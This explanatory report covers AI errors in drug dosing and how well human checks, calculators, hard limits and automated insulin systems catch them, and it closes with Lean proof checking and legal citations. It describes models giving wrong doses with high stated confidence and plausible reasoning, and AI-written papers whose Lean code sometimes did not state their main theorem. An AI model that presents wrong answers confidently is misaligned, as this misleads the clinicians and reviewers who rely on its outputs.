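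*Wrong rule* means that the model applies a rule that doesn't fit the patient, or only part of one that does. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of tramadol, an opioid whose dose should be reduced in older adults with severe kidney impairment. A model reduced the dose for a patient whose impairment was only moderate. The researchers tested 28 models and found that they were better at applying a safety rule than at dropping it when the patient didn't meet its conditions. The tramadol error leaves a patient in pain, but wrong rule errors can also cause overdoses. GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total was within the daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but it did not apply the limit of 1,000 mg for a single dose.

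There is little sign that this type of error is becoming less common. In DoseBench, all three versions of OpenAI's models refused about half of the prohibited doses. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, and reasoning might help, but even a model that reasons well needs information about which of several published rules its hospital follows.

*Missing context* means that the model answers without a fact that would change the answer. One person in DoseBench asked about taking another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg hadn't worked, but did not say when they had taken it. GPT-4o-mini recognised only 9.5% of the questions that lacked necessary information. GPT-5.4-mini recognised 69.0% and GPT-5.6-terra 78.6%, so these errors seem to be getting less common too. The improvement is fragile, though, since GPT-5.4-mini's figure fell to 33.3% when the researchers supplied the dosing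 rules.

### What a checker sees

An AI often gives good reasons for a wrong dose. In the kidney test, ChatGPT supported 15 of its 18 answers with equations describing how the body handles the drug, and the researchers judged the equations appropriate every time. Yet only half of its doses matched the literature. Claude correctly worked out how fast dialysis would clear the drug from the child's blood, then gave a daily dose between a quarter and a half of what the child needed, without explaining how it got from one to the other. This error is even easier for a hurried reader to miss, because the first few lines of the answer are correct.

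The model's stated confidence also reveals little about whether its answer is right. GPT-4o-mini rated its confidence 9 out of 10 both when it correctly refused 1,500 mg of paracetamol and when it approved 2,000 mg. GPT-5.6-terra averaged 9.2 when right and 8.6 when wrong. In the kidney test, ChatGPT never acknowledged that it might be unable to answer reliably, while Claude did every time. Claude's warning is more honest, but because it appears with every dose, a reviewer can't use it to decide which doses to recalculate.

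Some answers contain no number for the reviewer to check. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing AI failures, includes an example in which a doctor asks Claude Opus 4.7 about a 17 kg boy with an ear infection. The model recommends amoxicillin "at standard dosing". The boy should have 80–90 mg/kg a day, or about 1,360–1,530 mg. Nothing in the answer is obviously false, but the doctor still has to look up the dose per kilogram and calculate the total.

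*Size.* A tenfold overdose at least has a chance of looking strange. Most of the models' errors that researchers have described in enough detail to measure are smaller:

| Error | Dose compared with the correct dose or limit |
|---|---|
| Dalteparin order left at the wrong dose, by a person | 10 times |
| Weight in pounds entered as kilograms, by a person | 2.2 times |
| ChatGPT's nine local-anaesthetic overdoses, 2024 | 1.2 to 6.8 times, median 2.2 |
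| GPT-4o-mini's approval of 2,000 mg of paracetamol | 2 times |
| Opioid conversion without the usual reduction | 1.3 to 2 times |
| Claude's antibiotic dose, 2025 | 0.3 to 0.5 times |

ChatGPT's median overdose was the same size as the error from confusing pounds and kilograms, a kind of error that people in Bokser's emergency department failed to notice. These cases are few and uneven, and nobody has measured the sizes of AI and human dosing errors on the same patients. Still, it makes sense that choosing the wrong weight or skipping a dose reduction would usually change a dose by about a factor of two, while a misplaced decimal point changes it by a factor of ten.

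A nurse's slip usually affects one patient, but a model that has the wrong rule can make the same error for every patient the rule applies to. GPT-5.6-terra gave the same answer in 93.6% of repeated runs but was right on only 54.8% of questions, so asking it again would expose few of its mistakes. Asking a second chatbot is not a safe remedy either. ChatGPT and Copilot gave exactly the same overdose in three of Suppan's ten cases, including 270 mg of lidocaine where the limit was 40 mg, possibly because Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models.

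The errors can also be mostly in one direction. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in August 2026, compared chatbots' answers with guidelines on how long to stop blood thinners before a regional anaesthetic. ChatGPT and Gemini agreed with the guidelines about equally often, in 64% and 62% of answers. But ChatGPT's wrong times were all too short, which risks serious bleeding. Gemini's times were too short in 12% of its answers and too long in 22%.

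When an error repeats, reviewers have more chances to notice it, but more patients are exposed to it. If each reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of spotting a particular wrong rule, there is a 35% chance that ten reviewers in a row will miss it. Once someone spots it, the hospital can look for every other patient who received a dose under the same rule, which is impossible with a nurse's random slips. This works only if reviewers report the errors they correct and someone compares the reports.

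The inconsistency that Hambrick and colleagues found creates the opposite problem. When a chatbot gives a different dose each time, a reviewer can't learn which errors to expect, and a hospital that tests it once may see an unusually good answer. But asking twice would be useful, because if the answers differ, at least one is wrong.

AI errors may also occur where nurses don't expect them. In Levin's test, Llama 3 8B failed three questions that 91% to 98% of the nurses got right, but correctly answered the two that the nurses found hardest, which 83% and 85% of them got right. This result comes from one weak model and nine questions, so it proves little about current systems. If the pattern holds, nurses who choose which calculations to check by how hard they seem will check the wrong ones.

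## Letting a calculator do the arithmetic

A calculator can prevent arithmetic errors, and it can prevent the use of a wrong dosing rule if someone has built the right one into it. It can't detect that a weight is wrong or that the model has overlooked the patient's failing kidneys. In tool-augmented use, the model still does everything except the calculation, so safety depends largely on those other steps.

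### From the record to the order

For the 12 kg child with a fever, the model has to find the weight in the record, extract it along with the age and the strength of the liquid, and pick the rule of 15 mg/kg. It then has to pass the numbers to a program and report the program's answer of 7.5 mL.

*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 tasks that involved searching a database of hospital records and applying medical calculators. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, retrieved 71% of the data that the calculators needed. Current models would probably retrieve more, but *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found that models sometimes take a value from the wrong hospital admission. A dose calculated from a growing child's weight last year would be too small.

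The program needs exact values extracted from the patient's record, which may not contain all of them. *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a model apply 16 risk calculators to notes from an emergency department. The model did worst on two of them because it had made incorrect assumptions about missing values. A program will treat a guessed weight of 12 kg the same as a measured one unless its designers also require the source of the weight as an input.

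*Picking the formula.* Claude Opus 4.5 picked 67% of the calculators that Zhu and colleagues' tasks required. People find this hard too. In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025), two human annotators averaged 79.5% on 100 multiple-choice questions about which calculator to use, compared with 66.0% for the best model, OpenAI's o1. In Krohn-Grimberghe's test, giving the formula to a mid-range model, GLM-4.6V, raised its accuracy from 52% to 82%. A hospital could go further and let the model choose only from a list of approved rules.

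The model may send the calculator the wrong unit, or it may not use the calculator at all. Zhu and colleagues gave every model a tool for running code, but GPT-5 used it only about once in every 17 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 ran code about four times per task but searched for a reference only about once in every 12 tasks, so it was mostly applying formulas from memory, and only 34% of its results were right. A hospital that wants the calculator to do the arithmetic should therefore make its ordering system accept doses only from the calculator.

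*Reporting the result.* A correct answer still has to be entered in the order, and in the dalteparin case it wasn't. If the program writes its answer straight into the order, nobody has to retype it.

### Tested calculators and code written on the spot

In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (2025), Goodell and colleagues gave AI agents (models that can use tools and act in several steps) calculators built for specific tasks. Ahn's *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (2026) reports that the share of wrong answers fell from 64% to 4.8% for a GPT-based agent and from 88% to 16% for a LLaMA-based one. If both agents had the same calculators, the gap between 4.8% and 16% must come from how well each model chose a calculator and entered the inputs.

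Using the calculators also worked better than letting the models write their own code. Either way a computer does the arithmetic, but a hospital can test a calculator against known answers before any patient depends on it. Code that a model writes is new for each patient, and someone would have to read it to know whether it was right.

*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, from September 2026, measured how much this kind of code helps. The researchers gave models the correct formula and inputs for 1,100 cases, and the models either did the arithmetic themselves or wrote a program to do it. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

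| Model | Own arithmetic | Own code | Gain, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 75.3% | 3.3 points (−3.5 to 10.4) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.5% | 90.5% | 7.1 points (0.5 to 14.6) |

Writing code clearly helped the larger model but may not have helped the smaller one. In some of the remaining errors, the models converted units that didn't need converting. A model that did this with the feverish child's weight might divide 12 kg by 2.2. The program would run without errors, but the child would get less than half the right dose.

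The same researchers tested 22 hand-written calculators, which covered 440 of the 1,100 cases. The calculators got all 440 right when given correct inputs, and 97.5% right when the larger model had to extract the inputs. They gave no answer for the other 660 cases. A hospital can accept this because a doctor who gets no answer falls back on the usual method, whereas a wrong answer may lead the doctor to use it. But all 22 calculators were for laboratory, physical or date calculations, so the perfect score is not evidence about drug conversions.

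A middle way is to have a model write each calculator once for everyone to reuse. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (October 2026), GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for 55 calculators, wrote the programs and repaired them after testing each on eight examples. A small model then extracted the inputs from patient notes. The system got 86.7% of 1,100 cases right. Extraction errors caused 80 of the 146 wrong answers, and the generated calculators caused the other 66.

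Replacing the generated calculators with flawless ones would therefore raise accuracy to about 93%, and a person who caught every extraction error would raise it to 94%, so neither remedy is enough alone.

One of the 66 shows how a generated calculator can go wrong. The program converted doses from one steroid to another, and it checked the drug's name for "cortisone" before checking for "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated it as cortisone, a weaker drug. A patient on 163 mg of hydrocortisone would have received 4.9 mg of dexamethasone instead of the correct 6.0 mg. The arithmetic was correct and the dose looked normal, but the bug would affect everyone switching from hydrocortisone.

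Eight random examples are too few to find errors like this reliably. If a bug affects one case in ten, eight random tests have a 43% chance of missing it. The choice of cases also matters. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write 2,164 calculators from the summaries of medical papers, then checked 100 of them. The results agreed with hand calculations in 91.6% of tests with inputs that GPT-4 had made up, but in only 84.0% of tests with harder inputs that people had chosen, many of them close to a cut-off. For a dosing calculator, someone should test children just under and just over each weight limit, and a patient heavy enough to reach the maximum dose.

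A hand-written calculator needs the same testing. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the 55 calculators of MedCalc-Bench, the benchmark behind several of these studies. One calculator converts opioids to an equivalent dose of morphine, and for fentanyl patches it multiplied by 0.13 where the American guideline uses 2.4. For a patch that delivers 50 micrograms an hour, it would give 6.5 mg of morphine a day instead of the correct 120 mg. In another, someone had misspelled "liver disease" in the code, so the program silently gave no points to any patient who had it.

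Calculators can also go out of date. The September study flagged 16 of the 55 formulas for problems such as an old version or a doubtful coefficient, and current guidelines had already replaced four of them. Someone in the hospital has to be responsible for keeping each calculator up to date. Ahn notes that an agent connected to a faulty tool can spread its errors quickly, which is a good reason to keep the list of calculators short.

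### The right answer for the wrong weight

Suppose the hospital has done all of this, but the record gives the child's weight as 26.5 kg because someone entered it in pounds. The model copies the weight correctly, and the program calculates a dose of about 16.5 mL. More testing of the program would not catch the error, since 16.5 mL is the correct dose for a child who weighs 26.5 kg.

A wrong weight can also enter the calculation twice. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory notes that the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which estimates how well the kidneys clear drugs, depends on weight as well. The October study includes an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has 1.4 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product, in his blood:

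(140 − 87) × 48 ÷ (72 × 1.4) = 25 mL per minute

If someone had recorded his weight in pounds, as 105.8, the same formula would give 56, and his kidneys would appear to work more than twice as well as they do. A program could then skip the dose reduction he needs and multiply the dose per kilogram by 2.2 times his real weight.

Someone reviewing such a dose should spend the time on the inputs. For the paracetamol, these are the child's age and weight, the dosing rule, and the strength of the liquid. The reviewer can compare each one with its source without redoing the sum. That should help, because the nurses in the trial by Douglass and colleagues were much better at reading a label than at recalculating a dose.

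The weight has to be checked with the child, a parent or the scales, because the 26.5 kg in the record will match the program's figure even if it is wrong. Sometimes there is no measurement to check against. *Actual Weight in Kilograms*, a briefing from the American hospital group Providence, reports that about 25% of under-18s in Oregon's emergency departments are at risk of a miscalculated dose because nobody took their actual weight in kilograms.

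Equipment can prevent some of these errors. The State of Oregon's *Pediatric Weights Case Based Presentation* (2021) recommends scales locked to kilograms, records that accept only kilograms, and an alert when a weight is out of range for the child's age. The scales are the most useful against the pounds error because they never show a weight in pounds. A record that accepts only kilograms doesn't help much by itself, since people can still type a weight of 26.5 pounds into a box marked "kg". The alert would flag 26.5 kg for a two-year-old.

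The final number is still worth a quick look, because anyone who knows the drug might notice that a strong fentanyl patch can't equal 6.5 mg of morphine.

### Limits that work without anyone's attention

A **forcing function** is a physical or software design that makes a wrong action impossible, so nobody has to notice the mistake. Dosing software often has something close to this. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes soft stops, which usually only require the user to acknowledge a warning, from hard stops, which block a dangerous order or let it continue only after a significant step such as calling a pharmacist.

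Smart infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, use both kinds. A hospital loads the pump with a library of drugs and dose limits. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Clinicians overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could override. Many of these alerts concerned a large change in the rate, which nurses often make on purpose, so most of the overrides may have been reasonable. But nurses who dismiss 27 alerts for every one they act on will find it hard to take the next one seriously.

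Hard limits produced about 7% of all the alerts and 68% of what the researchers call "good catches", in which an alert led someone to reprogram the pump. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of hard limits, because the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, even though a nurse can also respond by leaving the drug library and running the pump without limits. They also couldn't tell whether the original settings were mistakes. All the researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

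Some hard limits have clearly stopped dangerous doses. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports that pumps at a hospital in Bogotá allowed at most 15 mg of midazolam an hour and blocked an attempt to give 200 mg. For noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, the limit was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram a minute, and staff tried to enter rates from 0.9 to 280. Someone may have a good reason to enter 0.9 for a very sick patient, but no one would enter 280 on purpose.

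These limits apply only when staff use the drug library. Because staff can bypass it, the limits aren't really a forcing function. In Bogotá, a third of the infusions ran without the library in the system's first year, compared with about 4% in the American company's data.

Doctors also override soft stops in prescribing software. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that doctors at two Saudi hospitals placed 5.1 million drug orders between 2015 and 2017, received 4.4 million alerts and overrode 95.2% of them. Almost 80% of the alerts warned about duplicate drugs, so doctors had to pick out dose-range warnings from among these. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites override rates between 49% and 96%.

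Clinicians sometimes overrode dose alerts that they should have followed. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) report in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that there were 5.0 adverse events for every 100 dose alerts that clinicians overrode inappropriately, compared with 1.3 for every 100 overridden appropriately.

Not every alert should be a hard stop, though. The systematic review describes an alert that was nearly a hard stop and caused clinically important delays in treatment. A hard stop suits doses that no patient should ever get, such as the tenfold dalteparin order that HSIB investigated. A hard limit at even three times the usual dose would have blocked that order without relying on a nurse to notice it.

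A limit also has to use the right measure, such as dose per kilogram of body weight instead of total dose. A common maximum for paracetamol is 4 g a day, but under a limit of 60 mg/kg, a 50 kg patient should have no more than 3 g. *Implementation and outcome of an electronic tool for detection of paracetamol overdose* describes a hospital where 525 patients on the drug weighed less than 50 kg, and 158 of them got more than 60 mg/kg in a day. The hospital's software, which took weight into account, flagged 116 of the 158 and missed the other 42.

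A limit per kilogram can't catch the pounds error, because the software divides 397.5 mg by 26.5 kg, gets exactly 15 mg/kg and accepts the order. The limit and the dose rely on the same wrong weight, so this is a shared-cause error between two pieces of software. A limit by age would catch it, because 397.5 mg is more than twice the British table's dose for a two-year-old. Both kinds of limit are worth having, since a child's recorded date of birth and weight are seldom both wrong.

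### Automated insulin delivery

In one common treatment for type 1 diabetes, software already changes the insulin dose many times a day without anyone approving each change. People with the disease make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and injecting too much can kill them. An automated system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. One widely used system, Control-IQ, gets a reading every five minutes, predicts the glucose level half an hour ahead, and adjusts the pump to deliver more insulin, less, or none. Users still enter the carbohydrates they eat.

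Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 168 people either to this system or to a sensor and pump without the automation. The share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. The automated group also spent slightly less time with low glucose. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, but one person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

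*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022) tested a device that leaves even less to the user. It needs only a body weight to start, then adjusts its own doses. Over 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a measure of long-term glucose, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in the 219 participants who used the device and stayed at 7.7% in those who received usual care. Severe low glucose was more frequent with the device, at 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years compared with 10.8 under usual care, though the difference could easily be chance.

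If someone entered that first weight in pounds, the early doses would be too large, but the sensor would soon register falling glucose and the device would cut back. Nobody needs to approve each dose, mainly because the system measures the effect of the insulin it has just given and can correct a mistake without identifying its cause. The correction has limits, because the pump can't take back insulin it has already delivered, and that insulin keeps working for hours. A faulty sensor is worse, because if it reads too high, the pump gives too much insulin and the readings don't show how low glucose has fallen. Regulators therefore set accuracy standards for the sensors as well.

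The task is also narrow. The software gives one drug to one person based on one main measurement, and it can take only a few actions. Control-IQ, for example, gives an automatic correction dose at most once an hour. It is a fixed control program, not a language model, so patients get the same version that was tested. The US Food and Drug Administration reviewed the 168-person trial before authorising the system in December 2019.

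Few other treatments have reached this stage. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, from October 2026, describes a similar system for blood-pressure drugs that uses a continuous measurement. The researchers discuss limits on the maximum dose and a "safe mode" in which the pump would return to a fixed rate and sound an alarm. So far they have tested the system in computer models, on the laboratory bench and in animals.

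Dosing paracetamol for a feverish child is almost as narrow a task as dosing insulin, but nothing measures the drug in the child's body after each dose. A program that calculates 16.5 mL from a wrong weight receives no feedback showing the mistake, and will calculate the same dose again four to six hours later.

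## Which tasks defeat a check made afterwards

Few drugs have a sensor like the one in automated insulin delivery, so a person usually has to catch a wrong dose by reviewing it. Their chance of catching it depends heavily on the task.

### What makes a task hard to check

A checker needs to compare the answer with a source that would still be right if the answer were wrong. For a child's weight, that means weighing the child rather than consulting the record the AI used. Sometimes no such source exists, because experts disagree about the right answer.

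Some answers take as long to check as to produce. A dose given only as "7.5 mL" is one example, so a hospital that wants the AI to save time will probably get a quicker and worse check. Other answers are much easier to check than to find. A pharmacist might spend an hour looking for a paper on an unusual drug interaction, but someone else can confirm in a minute that the paper exists.

Errors that look plausible are another problem. They get the least attention because reviewers slow down when something looks odd. That is probably why the emergency doctors in Yesil's account removed most of the unsupported claims in AI drafts but left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

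Better AI could lower the detection rate for the same reason. If new models stop making the silly mistakes first, the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are worst at catching. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports signs of this in law. Even the strongest models sometimes concede points the client didn't need to give up, or rely on decisions that courts have since set aside. The cases are real, and the text can read like ordinary legal writing. A hospital that measured its detection rate on last year's model may therefore overestimate the rate for this year's.

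There may also be too many items for the time available. In an invented example, an AI drafts 300 orders in a shift and a pharmacist has two hours to review them, or 24 seconds each. If a proper check takes 80 seconds, the pharmacist can check 90 orders and must approve the other 210 unchecked. Catching 66% of the errors in those 90, about the rate for a single nurse in the March 2026 trial, would catch only 20% of all errors. A real pharmacist would more likely skim all 300, which might be better or worse. Repetition probably doesn't help either. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the alerts repeated, and other research in which doctors responded less and less to an AI's prompts over a series of colonoscopies.

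A checker who could not have done the task can often judge only whether the answer sounds right. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite an argument that meaningful oversight requires a clinician with the knowledge to judge the output, enough attention to spare, the authority to overrule it and a real opportunity to step in. A junior doctor who has to approve an AI's answer to a specialist's question may lack the knowledge to judge it and be reluctant to overrule it. Being unable to do the task matters less when checking it takes a different skill. For example, a nurse who couldn't choose an antibiotic can still check whether the patient is allergic to it.

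Finally, the harm may be immediate or irreversible, which removes later chances to catch the error, even if it is easy to see. The mother in Bokser's case noticed the wrong weight after her child had taken four doses of an antibiotic. If the drug had been one that can stop a child's breathing, the first dose might have caused irreversible harm before she noticed.

### Comparing the expected harm

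A task can have several of these features and still be safer with AI, because people make errors too. To compare the two, a hospital can estimate

expected harm = *N* × *e* × *m* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of doses, *e* is the error rate, *m* is the miss rate of the check and *h* is the average harm from each error that gets through. The numbers below are invented.

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
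| Doses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Wrong doses | 200 | 50 |
| Share the check catches | 66% | 20% |
| Errors that get through | 68 | 40 |
| Harm, if every error counts as 1 | 68 | 40 |
| Harm, if each AI error counts as 2 | 68 | 80 |

The check on the AI is very poor, but the AI makes so few errors that it is still safer when all errors are equally harmful. People become the safer choice once an AI error does more than 1.7 times (68 ÷ 40) the harm of a human one. At equal harm, people would also be safer if the AI's error rate were above 0.85%.

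*h* has to be the average harm of the errors that get through, which can differ a lot from the average for all the errors the AI makes. Suppose that 10 of the AI's 50 wrong doses are tenfold overdoses that each do 20 units of harm, and the other 40 are doses of about twice the right size that each do 1 unit. The average over all 50 is 4.8 units. Suppose also that the check catches nine of the tenfold overdoses and one of the others. It catches only 20% of the errors, but the 40 it misses do 20 + 39 = 59 units of harm, or about 1.5 each. Multiplying those 40 errors by 4.8 would give 192, more than three times too much. This check is well worth having, despite its low detection rate.

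### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

A hospital knows how many doses it gives. Researchers have measured fairly well how often nurses miss errors, though mostly in simulations. Only a handful of studies have measured this for reviewers of AI output, and few of those involved doses.

The Kenyan clinics are unusual in having error counts for people and AI in the same consultations. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers found wrong or unsafe dosing in the clinicians' first notes in 61 of 1,469 consultations (4.2%) and in the AI's recommendations in 6 (0.4%). This tenfold difference isn't a fair comparison, because the clinicians had to write down a treatment, while the AI commented on what they had written and may often have had no reason to propose a dose. The reviewers also counted any safety concern in the clinicians' notes, but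 only actively harmful recommendations from the AI.

The miss rate in the same study depends heavily on what counts as a miss. The clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of the 115 harmful recommendations fully and 42 partly, so the rate is 22% if only full adoption counts and 58% if partial adoption counts too.

The estimate of average harm is by far the weakest input. Follow-up reviews in Kenya found no patients hurt by the harmful recommendations, but only 67 of those recommendations were fully or partly adopted, so the true rate of harm could still be around 4%. Estimates for ordinary administration errors range from 1% to 4%, so the Kenyan result can't show whether AI errors are more or less harmful than human ones.

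The reviewers' severity ratings come closest to a comparison, but they used different scales for the AI's mistakes and the clinicians', so the result is not much better than a guess. They considered 37 of the AI's 115 harmful recommendations (32%) to be major safety concerns. They rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 137 of the 547 consultations (25%) where the clinician's own notes raised a concern. On these figures, serious errors would be about 1.3 times as common among the AI's mistakes as among the clinicians', which is less than the 1.7 times needed to reverse the invented example.

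Incident reports don't measure the harm per error. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an analysis of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning, 16% of which described actual harm. Nobody knows how often those devices were used or how many of their errors went unreported, so 16% is not the harm per error. Prospective trials could measure it, but they are rare. A 2026 review identified 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real patient data.

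A hospital that doesn't know *h* can still calculate the break-even ratio and ask its pharmacists whether the AI's errors could plausibly be that much worse. The pharmacists may well disagree about a ratio of 1.7, but they probably won't about a ratio of 20.

### Five dosing tasks

The table sorts five tasks by the features above. The entries are judgements, not measurements, and a hospital could change several of them by redesigning the task.

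| | Weight-based calculation | Opioid conversion | Expanding abbreviations | Drug for a rare condition | Dose during resuscitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent source | Scales, table of doses by age | No agreed one | The original note and its author | Few | Scales, if there was time to use them |
| Quicker to check than to do | Yes, if the inputs are visible | No | Yes, if the original is visible | No | Yes, with a table prepared earlier |
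| Errors look normal | Sometimes | Often | Usually | Often | Sometimes |
| Number of items | High | Moderate | High | Low | Low, but all at once |
| Checker could do the task | Yes | Often not | The author could | Often not | Yes |
| Time to correct an error | Usually some | Sometimes only hours | Usually some | Depends on the drug | Almost none |

Human checking works best for weight-based dose calculations, as long as the hospital weighs the child in kilograms, uses a validated program to calculate the dose, and has people check only the inputs.

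*An opioid conversion* also looks like a calculation, but the reviewer has nothing firm to check it against. Published studies of infants disagree about something as basic as how much fentanyl equals a milligram of morphine. Among those in *Opioid equipotency conversions for hospitalized infants*, some equate 1 mg of intravenous morphine with 0.05 mg of fentanyl, while another relies on a source that gives 0.01 to 0.02 mg. For an infant on 0.1 mg of fentanyl a day, the morphine dose comes out as follows:

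0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2 mg

0.1 ÷ 0.02 = 5 mg

0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10 mg

One research team called its factor of 0.05 "conservative", which is true for a switch from fentanyl to morphine because it gives the least morphine. For a switch from morphine to fentanyl, the same factor gives the most fentanyl, up to five times as much as the alternatives. These studies converted doses for research, and clinicians may not have prescribed from them, but a reviewer who looked up the factor could find any of the three.

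The usual dose cut of a quarter to a half then leaves more room for judgement. *Beyond the Ladder* also gives a range for the extra doses a patient may take for breakthrough pain, usually starting at 10–15% of the daily opioid dose. For someone on 120 mg a day, that is 12 to 18 mg. A reviewer can reject 40 mg, but if the AI suggests 18 mg for a frail patient who should have had 12 mg, the reviewer has no reason to object based on the number alone.

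Many of the people who would approve these doses have little confidence in their own conversions. *Barriers to Safe Opioid Prescribing in Al-Ahsa Hospitals* found this among physicians outside anaesthesia and palliative care, especially for fentanyl and methadone. Pharmacists caught errors, but only when they happened to review the order, and staff knew of no approved conversion table in any of the hospitals. Adopting one table and one rule for the reduction would help a lot, because a reviewer could then at least tell whether a dose followed the rule, although the table itself could still be wrong.

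*Expanding abbreviations* in discharge papers can be easy or nearly impossible to check, depending on who does the checking. In the Kenyan study, misread drug names and wrongly expanded abbreviations accounted for 14 of the 50 consultations in which the AI made something up. The AI expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". The clinician who had just typed "FGC" would notice the error at once, but a family doctor who receives the finished letter a week later sees only the expansion.

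So the check has to happen while the author is still there, with the original abbreviation shown beside the expansion. Even then, the author may not check carefully, because a discharge letter may contain dozens of abbreviations and the interesting part of the work is already finished. A hospital could also tell the AI to leave abbreviations alone, which would sacrifice little compared with most bans.

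*Choosing a drug for a rare condition* goes wrong for different reasons. The doctor may never have seen a case, and there may be no guideline, only a few case reports that the AI has already summarised. Both people and AI also seem to be weak at choosing drugs. Of the 115 harmful recommendations in Kenya, 54 concerned an inappropriate medicine and only 6 a dose. The clinicians' own notes showed the same pattern, with 272 concerns about the choice of medicine and 61 about the dose. Most of these cases were everyday illnesses, such as coughs and stomach complaints, and rare conditions are presumably harder.

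A specialist who treats the condition every week could quickly check the AI's choice of drug, and such cases are rare enough that a hospital could send them all to one. That is a much better check than approval by whoever is on duty. The dose must still be chosen afterwards, and someone can check it in the ordinary way.

*A dose during resuscitation* can't wait the several minutes that an ordinary second check takes, because the child's heart has stopped. The team can calculate the dose and would probably recognise a tenfold error if they had time to think. Reviewing the record the next day may help later patients, but it comes too late for that child.

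The check therefore has to come first. Staff can work out a child's emergency doses on admission, have a colleague check them against a measured weight, and keep the list by the bed. AI could help prepare that list as safely as it could help with any other weight-based dose. This doesn't work for a child who arrives in cardiac arrest, because someone has to estimate the weight.

### Proofs that a computer checks

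In mathematics, some checks no longer depend on anyone's attention. A mathematician or an AI can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Lean* that users need to trust only the kernel, a small program that does the final check and rejects an incorrect proof. They don't have to trust the proof's author or the rest of Lean's software. De Moura counts more than 250,000 installations, and Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Lean's main library of checked mathematics has passed two million lines.

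This removes most of the features that defeat a human reviewer. The kernel doesn't get tired or defer to a famous author, and it rejects plausible mistakes as well as absurd ones. But the check takes computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that when Anthropic produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the mathematician it asked to look at the code ran out of computer memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. The post also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let a false proof through. De Moura points out that Lean has several independent kernels, so a suspicious user can run a proof through another one.

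A person still has to check that the theorem is the right one. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate means that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, not that the statement means what the reader thinks. An example from Xena looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The example uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but would accept a correct proof of a true statement that isn't the one the author meant.

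In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI, and Xena reports that about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three of the papers over a sign error, none of which had Lean code. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who took the presence of Lean code to mean that the main theorem was proved would have been wrong in those cases.

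Reading the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. Taylor says that about ten hours of classes were enough to check confidently that the results in his own papers were stated correctly in Lean. But some statements take a lot of work to check. The statement of one AI-produced proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones.

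A validated dose calculator also depends on someone checking the patient's weight. A computer can check an answer only if someone can specify exactly what a right answer is. That is simple for paracetamol at 15 mg/kg, but nobody has managed to do it for a frail patient's first dose of a new opioid.

### Court citations that nobody looks up

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases. Lawyers have a check for this error that is nearly as good, since anyone can find out whether a case exists by typing its citation into a free tool that Hicks describes. Some lawyers don't use it, even though the danger has been public since at least 2023, when an American judge fined two lawyers over invented cases.

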